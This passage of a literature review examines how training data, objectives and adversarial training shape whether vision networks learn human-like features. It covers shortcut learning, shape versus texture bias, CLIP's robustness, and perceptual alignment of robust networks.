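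For each training collection, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks: error consistency, shape bias, the ClickMe maps, the similarity of distorted image patches, the perceived gloss of surfaces, and how people's labels divide on ambiguous CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Benchmark | Human level | Best α | Result at the best mixture |
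|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of patches | 83% agreement | about 0.6 | Highest agreement on which patch is closer to the original |
| Gloss | Not measured | about 0.5 | Closer to people than two earlier models |
| Division of labels | Cross-entropy of 0.55 | about 0.8 | Lowest cross-entropy of the eleven |
| Error consistency | κ of 0.39 | about 0.5 to 0.6 | Above both pure objectives, below Imagen |
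| Shape bias | 0.96 | about 0.5 to 0.6 | Close to 0.7 |
| ClickMe maps | 1, by definition | about 0.3 | Above both pure objectives |

Neither pure objective did best on any benchmark. The gloss result also revises a 2021 finding by Storrs and colleagues that an unsupervised generative network predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a supervised classifier. Their two networks had different architectures. With the architecture fixed, pure classification did better than pure generation, and an even mixture did better than both.

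However, the purely generative network could hardly have won on some benchmarks. Error consistency, shape bias and the division of labels all require the network to choose a class, and its choices are arbitrary because nothing in its training connects its scores to the labels. The tests of gloss and patch similarity are fairer because they use the network's internal representations.

Shape bias kept rising as α increased, so it is also a doubtful example of a peak in the middle. The best mixture is intermediate apparently because the comparison with people also includes accuracy. The trend is still informative. The researchers suggest that texture is often enough to identify a class, while a model of whole images also has to capture how the parts fit together.

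They tested this by adjusting the conflicting shape-and-texture images to make them more probable under each network. Shape bias rose in networks with α of 0.3 or more and barely changed in the pure classifier. Blurring can't explain the differences among the eleven networks either, because they all received the same inputs.

The experiment is small by current standards. Most settings had two training runs, and the CIFAR-10 ones had three. The ImageNet networks processed compressed codes from a separately trained image model instead of pixels, which saved computation. That model's own features scored lower than the mixtures, so the model alone can't explain the gains. Nobody knows whether the same mixtures would work best in larger networks trained on pixels.

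The best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single mixture makes a network most like people. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that tasks about categories favour classification and tasks about the image itself favour generation, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. None of the six benchmarks includes an adversarial attack, so the study doesn't show whether mixing the objectives makes features less fragile.

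### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that making the training task cruder made networks more like people on several measures. They kept pure classification and changed only the categories. The result is evidence against the view that human-like features require a richer objective.

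To make the categories, they took representations of 1.26 million ImageNet photographs from a pretrained network, such as CLIP. They found the direction in which the representations vary most and split the photographs at the median, which gives two groups. Splitting along the next direction gives four groups, and a third split gives eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict each photograph's group, and compared them with networks trained the same way on the usual 1,000 classes.

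Their main measure compares patterns of similarity in the network and the brain. For every pair of images, they calculated how different the network's two responses were and how different the brain's were, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. The brain data came from scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques.

The new networks did as well as or better than the 1,000-class networks in higher visual areas of both species, even with as few as eight categories. Training made little difference in early visual areas, and an untrained network best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex.

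The advantage was larger for people's similarity judgments, based on the odd-one-out responses for THINGS. For 82% of the objects, a simple network trained on eight categories from CLIP matched these judgments better than the 1,000-class network did. It also did better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. The pattern held for three more modern architectures, though with only one training run per setting.

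The result for brain data depends on the measure. When Mehta and Bonner predicted the brain responses by regression, which can reweight features, networks trained on eight categories came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. So the 1,000-class network probably has much of the same information but gives less weight to broad distinctions, such as animal versus vehicle. But cutting its representation down to the main directions of variation didn't make it as human-like as the coarse networks, so giving more weight to a few directions isn't enough.

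These results show that a network can become more human-like on some measures without modelling the images at all. They don't contradict the case for mixed objectives, because the two studies used different benchmarks. A network could learn broad categories that match people's sense of similarity and still respond to texture or gloss differently from people.

The work on feature averaging by Li, Pan and colleagues suggests that coarse categories make networks easier to attack, since finer labels made networks more robust. Mehta and Bonner didn't attack their networks, so it's still unclear whether the labels that bring a network closer to people's similarity judgments also make its features more fragile.

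### What the pretrained model contributes

A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes. But as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge, this limit applies to the label and not to the knowledge used to choose the categories. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and its first split separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The new network doesn't have to discover that this distinction matters, because every label encodes it.

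The concern is greatest for the claim about small datasets. Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 photographs matched human similarity judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. But they needed so few examples partly because their labels came from the full ImageNet collection and from CLIP, which had already learned from far more images.

Information from CLIP can't fully explain the result. The new network matched people better than CLIP did, so it wasn't just a copy. Networks trained on categories taken from AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet's own 1,000 labels, also beat the 1,000-class network on human similarity at every number of categories from two to 64. Those categories contain no information from captions or extra photographs. Networks trained on categories from DINOv3, which learns without human labels, beat the 1,000-class network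 with eight or more categories.

Mehta and Bonner also built eight categories by hand, according to whether an object is natural or artificial, small or large, and usually found indoors or outdoors. A network trained on these categories matched the 1,000-class network on human brain data and did better on similarity judgments. It did slightly worse on both than the network trained on CLIP's categories. Although no pretrained network defined the eight categories, they still depend on human knowledge, because the researchers chose the three distinctions for their known importance in the visual cortex.

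Broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, were less effective. They beat the 1,000 classes on human similarity only with ten or more categories, and on brain data only with 57.

Networks trained on categories that grouped photographs by raw pixel properties, such as brightness and contrast, matched higher visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Having few categories is therefore not enough for a good match. In every successful case, the distinctions between categories came from a person or an already trained network.

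## When several features predict the label, what decides which one is learned?

A network trained to detect collapsed lungs can lower its training error by detecting either the collapse itself or the chest drain, since both predict the label. To find out what determines which feature a network learns, researchers build datasets in which they know every useful feature and control how well each predicts the label.

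### Easy features beat harder ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images of simple objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one experiment, they chose the training images so that shape and colour always went together. All the triangles might be red, for example, so either feature could identify the class. In another, they paired shape with texture. They trained two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict each feature from the networks' activations.

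Both networks learned one feature better than the other. Colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, so training mostly strengthened the feature that was already easier to read. In some layers of AlexNet, the feature that was harder to read became even harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

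A network can also rely on an easy feature when a harder one predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can detect, and the other half contained a hard one that depends on a combination of inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network could learn it, and relied on it when the easy feature was little better than chance. But once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on that one.

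Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even stronger preference for simple features. Each of their inputs had 50 features, all of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands of values, so a classifier needed four thresholds. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values among the test examples, the trained networks did no better than chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features made no difference. Networks trained without the simple feature did learn the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

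The same happened with pictures that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four large image classifiers used only the digits, although one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle half of the pictures alone.

Researchers call this preference for simple features simplicity bias. It can reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data. When Shah and colleagues made the simple feature predict the label for only 95% of examples, while the complex features predicted it for all of them, the networks still used only the simple feature and classified about 95% of test examples correctly.

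Simplicity bias can also make a network easier to attack. To fool a classifier that used all 50 features, an attacker would have to change many of them, but these networks fail when one feature changes. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool a network on most of the digit-and-vehicle pictures, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digits. Adversarial training on the artificial data made networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored every complex feature. As in the clusters Frei and colleagues studied, the data allowed a more robust classifier than the one training found.

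Evidence from natural photographs is harder to get. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut.

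### Availability against predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They built inputs of the form

x = α₁ · z₁ · w₁ + α₂ · z₂ · w₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the values of two features, w₁ and w₂ are fixed random directions, and α₁ and α₂ set how large each feature is in the input. Since the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the weaker one. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

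In one test, the first feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the second 85%, but the second was 64 times as large. Networks relied too much on the second feature, and deeper networks relied on it more. Networks without a nonlinear function such as ReLU showed little of this bias.

They also derived an approximate rule for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, which are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α · μ. Here μ is the distance of each class's average from zero in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network should therefore become more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as large as the more accurate one. The derivation relies on several simplifications, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

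In an image, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

They also trained the network to classify birds in composite pictures, with birds cut from one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The bird indicated the class 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the effect. The same bias towards easily extracted features would explain why a network relies on a chest drain when the lung is also visible, if the drain is easier to extract than the lung's faint edge.

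### How an easy feature starves a harder one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one way that this preference can develop. In ordinary classification with two classes, the strength of the training signal from one example is

1 / (1 + exp(y · s))

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and s is the network's score. At the start of training, s is close to zero and the signal is 0.5. The network picks up the easy feature first, which pushes the score towards the correct label. By the time y · s reaches 5, the signal has dropped to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. Any harder feature in the same example depends on the same signal, so the network now learns it about 75 times more slowly. Only examples that the easy feature gets wrong still produce a strong signal, and if it gets none wrong, the harder feature may never develop.

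*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for two features in a simplified network, that if the features are linked through shared examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) · s². This discourages the very confident scores that make the training signal disappear.

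One test of spectral decoupling used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. Spectral decoupling still let the network use colour, but kept it from becoming so confident about colour that shape had no influence.

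Ease of learning can't be the only reason ordinary training did poorly, because colour also predicted the label better than shape did in the training data. Relying on colour was therefore justified by the training examples.

Spectral decoupling also raised accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 67.7%, without reducing clean accuracy. But its penalty on scores can weaken the gradients that the attack depends on, so a different attack might succeed more often.

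### Features that a network learns well but represents weakly

Even when a network learns both features, it may represent them very unequally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several unrelated features through separate outputs, so all were equally necessary. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in its last hidden layer each feature explained.

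*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one only about 5%. Part of this gap comes from the order of learning. In the 2024 study, training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads it over more directions. Accounting for these as well eliminated the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

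How often a feature appears also affects how much of the representation it takes up. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both almost perfectly. Testing a model's answers can therefore miss this kind of imbalance.

The imbalance may affect robustness. Lampinen and colleagues needed a much smaller change to the network's activations to reverse its answer about the hard feature than to reverse its answer about the easy one. They did not test whether the same is true of changes to the input.

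Networks sometimes represent a complex feature more strongly than a simple one. When trained to report the colour, shape and texture of one object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they still learned colour fastest. With three objects in each image and a different task, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. The architecture and the task therefore interact, which makes it hard to predict from the data alone which feature a network will favour.

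### Texture against shape

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet usually classified the images used to measure shape bias by texture, whereas people usually classified them by shape. The researchers also trained networks on restyled photographs, in which texture no longer indicated the class, and these networks relied more on shape. Changing the training images could therefore change which feature a network relied on, even with the same architecture.

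In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that smaller, common alterations to training images, such as blurring, also shifted networks towards relying on shape, and did so more than changes of architecture did. These alterations leave the labels unchanged but make fine texture less reliable for predicting them.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* tested reliance differently, by weakening one kind of feature at a time in ordinary photographs. The researchers disrupted the outline of an object by cutting each image into nine squares and shuffling them. Using 36 squares disrupted its parts as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that they retained.

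| | 9 squares | 36 squares | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the researchers broke up the parts of objects than when they smoothed the texture. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

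However, the two changes differ in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about half of an image's texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of its shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. The comparison with people is safer, since people and networks saw the same altered images. Networks also did better when only shape remained than when only texture did, which supports the conclusion.

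Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's score on the 36 squares with the same architecture. Modern training also alters images more heavily, sometimes in ways that resemble the test, so the higher score may only reflect practice with broken-up images. EfficientNet did poorly despite modern training, so architecture or capacity probably matters too.

Which feature a network relies on also depends on the kind of images it is trained on. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Texture is often a sensible way to recognise a field or a residential area from above, and whether it is a proxy depends on what people mean by the label.

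### Training on an infant's view

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a network on degraded images before clearer ones. They based the degradation on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. Early images were blurred, with weak colour and little visible contrast, and later ones were progressively clearer. All the tests used sharp images, so blurred test images can't explain any rise in shape bias, though they did explain OpenCLIP's.

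On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the infant-like training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a third reached 0.90, within the human range. Lu and colleagues chose these versions after trying many settings and comparing shape bias with accuracy, so the shape-bias scores are probably somewhat inflated.

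Contrast had the largest effect. Training with only the development of contrast gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three aspects together. The researchers suggest that strong contrasts mostly outline whole objects, while weak ones contain much of the texture. Removing weak contrasts would then make texture less available while the network forms its first features.

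The order of the images also mattered. A network shown the same range of degraded images in random order relied less on shape than the one that saw them in developmental order. This fits the finding that features learned early take up more of a representation, though most of the comparisons used only one training run per setting.

A harder test used scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. The infant-trained network correctly classified the shape in 36.2% of these images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for a network trained on restyled photographs. The network trained on restyled photographs had one of the highest shape-bias scores, but its representations grouped the images mainly by scene. Removing texture as a cue evidently did not lead it to combine distant parts into a whole.

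*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the idea to networks that learn from videos of objects without labels. Infant-like changes in colour, sharpness and continuity over time made these networks more robust to corrupted images, so the benefit doesn't depend on a classification objective.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP loses much less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers when test images differ from standard photographs. Its training images, use of captions and contrastive objective also set it apart from them, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined these differences separately. The number of images, the captions and the contrastive objective each explained little or none of the advantage. But switching from captioned ImageNet photographs to YFCC, a more varied collection of photos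 from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. The captions helped mainly by making it easy to assemble a large and varied training set.

This result casts doubt on the common view that language supervision made CLIP match people more closely. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* suggests this explanation for why CLIP was the closest match in its tests, but that comparison didn't hold the training images constant. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

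Even if the training data are responsible for CLIP's performance, they could help in two ways. Varied images might make a network learn features that work in many settings, or they might include drawings and odd viewpoints like those in the tests. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP after removing web images that closely resembled the test sets. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches can't explain all of CLIP's performance. In 2024, they separated natural photographs from drawings and other renditions, and found that having seen the same kind of image in training explained much of CLIP's performance. Varied data probably help in both ways, and a good score on drawings is weak evidence of new features if the model trained on many drawings.

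### Correcting a known proxy

If people know which feature is the proxy, they can balance the data so that the proxy no longer predicts the label, or give more weight to the examples where it fails. *Gradient Starvation* compares methods on telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a proxy for hair colour.

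| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Group DRO, which trains the network to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss, more than doubled accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by about three points. But it requires a label for the gender shown in each training image. Spectral decoupling doesn't need those labels during training, though the researchers had to tune four settings for this task. For the coloured digits, they tuned every method using the test data, in which they had deliberately reversed the colours, so the tuning still depended on someone knowing about the proxy.

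A correction that takes less computation is to keep the network's features and change only how it uses them. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that retraining just the last layer, on data where the proxy no longer predicts the label, can be enough to stop a network from relying on the proxy. This works when the network has already learned the intended feature from the original data but its last layer gives that feature too little weight.

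Retraining the last layer can't restore a feature that the earlier layers never computed. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments suggest when it should work. Their image networks often kept some information about features they didn't use, which a new last layer could recover. But in the network trained on zeros and ones, even a nonlinear classifier could barely decode the hard feature unless the network was already using it.

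Balancing the data also cannot correct a proxy that nobody has noticed. In the chest X-rays, a radiologist first had to notice the drains. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can harm one group even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the network to learn than others.

### Separating data, objective and architecture

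Most of these experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed, so they can show that it matters but not how its effect compares with theirs. A better experiment would train networks on every combination of several datasets, objectives and architectures. The datasets would contain the same objects and differ only in how reliable and available a known proxy is. The objectives could include classification, contrastive learning and masked prediction, with the same image alterations and amount of training. Each combination would need several runs from different starting weights.

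Researchers would then reverse the proxy in the test images and measure how far accuracy falls. For networks trained without labels, they would first fit a last layer on balanced data, so that the labels don't reintroduce the proxy. They would also check whether each network still represents the intended feature, since a network that represents the feature but doesn't use it needs a different remedy from one that never learned it.

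The averages would show how much each ingredient changes reliance on the proxy, and the individual combinations would show where the ingredients interact. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that interactions could be large, because the same architecture favoured shape in one task and colour in another. Each ingredient's share of the variation would also depend on the range of conditions tested. If the proxy's reliability varied from 50% to 100% while the architectures were nearly identical, almost all of the variation would seem to come from the data.

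## Does adversarial training produce features that people recognise?

Researchers credit adversarial training more often than any other objective with making a network's features resemble people's. It minimises E[ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ], the average loss after the worst allowed change to each image, and so penalises reliance on features that such changes can reverse. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, for example, the weak cues help a linear classifier on clean inputs but hurt it under attack, so adversarial training favours the strong cue.

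In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) share Ilyas and colleagues' view that the adversarial training objective acts as a prior. They expect that a network will learn features like the ones people use if it has to ignore the changes that people ignore. But a network could also satisfy the objective by becoming less sensitive to all changes, or by relying on robust features that people don't recognise.

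### Recovering images from a robust network

Engstrom and colleagues tested what a network's representation preserves, using the method with which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their dataset. They changed the pixels of one photograph until its representation nearly matched that of another. The altered photograph still looked like the first one when they used an ordinary ResNet-50, but looked like the second when the network had been adversarially trained. The adversarially trained network gave the same result when they started from random noise, and when the second photograph showed a kind of object absent from the training data.

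They then limited how much the pixel values could change. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target after a small change. The robust network's representation came close only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training, so training against small changes had also affected how the network responds to large ones.

In another test, the researchers adjusted an image to maximise a single number in the network's representation. This produced hard-to-interpret patterns with ordinary networks but recognisable parts of objects with robust ones. In robust networks, raising the same number produced the same concept from different starting images, and the test photographs with the highest values for that number also contained the concept. Most of this evidence is example pictures, which is a weaker test than asking people to name what they see without telling them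 what to expect.

A robust network's gradients also tend to follow the visible parts of an object, whereas an ordinary network's look like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes this to "off-manifold robustness". Natural images occupy only a small region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and this region is called the manifold. A network is robust in this way if its output changes little when an image moves out of that region.

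Adversarial training could make a network's gradients recognisable by making the network less sensitive to noise, without producing any new features. Suppose a network's output changes at a rate of 3 in a direction in which photographs naturally vary, and at a rate of 4 in a direction that leads away from photographs. Then 64% of the gradient's squared length lies in the second direction. If training reduces the second rate to 0.4, that share falls to under 2%, and the gradient looks like a plausible change to a photograph, even though the network's response to natural variation hasn't changed.

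Performance on other tasks is also indirect evidence. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better? (2020)* compared robust and ordinary networks on 12 new classification tasks, object detection, and outlining individual objects. The robust networks consistently did as well or better, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Their features seem more widely useful, but a feature can be useful for many tasks without being one that people use. Gorton and Lewis's finding that sparse autoencoders reconstruct robust networks' activations more accurately is indirect evidence too, because features that are easier to separate are not necessarily easier to recognise.

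### Using robust networks to change what people see

If people and robust networks share features, an attack designed on a robust network should affect people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers altered the images using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones.

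The researchers measured the overall size of each change as they had for CIFAR-10, but the images were much larger. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart on this scale, and random changes of up to 30 don't affect what people report. Changes of size 30 designed using the ordinary network also had little effect. But when the researchers designed them using a network trained against changes of size 3, about 90% of the time people no longer reported the original category.

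The changes could also steer people towards a chosen category, which they reported 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of that category, within the same limit, had no such effect. Showing the images for anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how much the changes disrupted recognition, so the brief viewing time can't fully explain the result.

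This is the best evidence that robust networks and people share some features, because it shows that the networks can predict which changes will affect people. However, the changes are larger than those in most attacks. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, alters each one by about 20/255, which viewers may well notice. The changes therefore aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, although they are small relative to the distance between photographs.

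The match is also incomplete. Changes had to be about twice as large for people as for another robust network to have the same effect. More robustness didn't always help, since changes designed on a network trained against changes of size 10 disrupted people's answers less than those designed on the network trained against size 3.

### Images that are the same only to the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite mismatch, large differences between images that a network ignores. They adjusted an image of noise until one layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people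 should be able to recognise the object in the metamer.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from the early layers of ordinary networks, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers. The same was true of networks trained without labels. Training on restyled photographs, which increases shape bias, didn't make metamers from the last layers easier to recognise.

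Adversarial training made the metamers from late layers significantly easier to recognise in all five of the vision models tested, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But many metamers remained unrecognisable, and people's performance may look better than it is because they chose from only 16 categories.

To test whether smoother images explained the improvement, the researchers also made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet while penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. People recognised these metamers more often than the unpenalised ones, but less often than those from an adversarially trained network. Smoothness therefore explains only part of the improvement.

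Robustness itself didn't predict how recognisable a model's metamers were. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between the two was 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between adversarially trained models and all the others. Among 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, neither adversarially trained, were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

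Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how many images a network accepts as examples of a class. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident in the class. After collecting many such images, they calculated the number of dimensions in which the images vary:

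(sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main axes. Ten axes with equal variance give 10, while two axes with variances of 9 and 1 give only about 1.2.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network accepted for a class varied in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 250 for the most robust networks and 10 for real photographs of a class. Nearly all the accepted images looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced some that people could recognise, such as horses, dogs and deer, and these came from the classes whose accepted images varied in the fewest dimensions. A network that classified 43% of attacked images correctly produced no recognisable images.

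Part of this drop may come from the method. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the search stops while the image is still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the original noise. The 90% threshold is also well above the 60% to 70% confidence that robust networks typically have in photographs they classify correctly. The measured dimensions are therefore a rough guide to how many images each network accepts.

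The directions in which the images vary are more informative. Salvatore and colleagues found that, even in robust networks, these directions matched those of photographs barely better than chance. The images from robust networks did come closer to photographs in their balance of coarse and fine detail. So a network can become much better at rejecting noise, and even produce smoother images, without learning how real horses differ from one another.

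### Where robust networks draw the line between categories

A network's features might also match people's on ordinary photographs but lead to different decisions on unusual images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, each with high confidence. One image, for example, was classified as a lion by one network and as a garbage truck by the other. They used an image generator trained on photographs so that most of the images would contain something object-like. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

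The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice had to match exactly one of the two networks being compared. However, no network did clearly better than the others, whereas in a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached at least 85.5%. The images weren't simply ambiguous, since the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

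A fairer comparison used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a standard that differs from the human one. Networks with higher accuracy under attack didn't agree with people significantly more often.

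Reznik and colleagues didn't test any ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training makes a network agree more with people. They cite a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that made this comparison on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training may therefore improve agreement with people up to a point, after which further robustness adds little.

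### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training treats every change within the budget as one that the network should ignore, which is a mistake if some of those changes turn the image into something else. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. This changed the image by 19 in overall size, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that resists all changes of size 19 must therefore still answer "goldfinch" when given the image of the pineapple.

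A better measure of distance would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues show that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, copying the label of the nearest labelled example would classify every image correctly.

The researchers tested the trade-off on MNIST digits. To turn one digit into another, they found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations. They then moved each pixel towards that image by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

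With a limit of 0.3, the automatic method changed people's answer for 21% of the images. On those images, an ordinary network gave people's new answer 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did. The number of images is small, but the researchers found the same trend across a series of networks. Those trained to resist larger changes recognised the new digit less often.

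Even a mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this failure. One defence was proven to keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 50 digits altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never alter the correct label.

An artificial task shows why training can produce such a network. Suppose each input contains two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the class. The second is 1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general, but its sign matches the class 95% of the time in a curated training set. If an attacker can change each number by 0.6, the first can go from 0.5 to −0.1 and change sign, while the second can only go from 1 to 0.4. Adversarial training therefore favours a network that relies on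 the second number. When an attack flips the sign of the first number, the true class changes but the network's prediction stays the same.

The second number is a robust proxy. The researchers suggest a real example in MNIST, where the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under changes of 0.4 per pixel. A chest drain in an X-ray could be another. Nothing in adversarial training discourages such features, and it may even make a network rely on them more.

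Altering the training images in ways that don't change the class can weaken robust proxies. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. But networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Robustness to one kind of change

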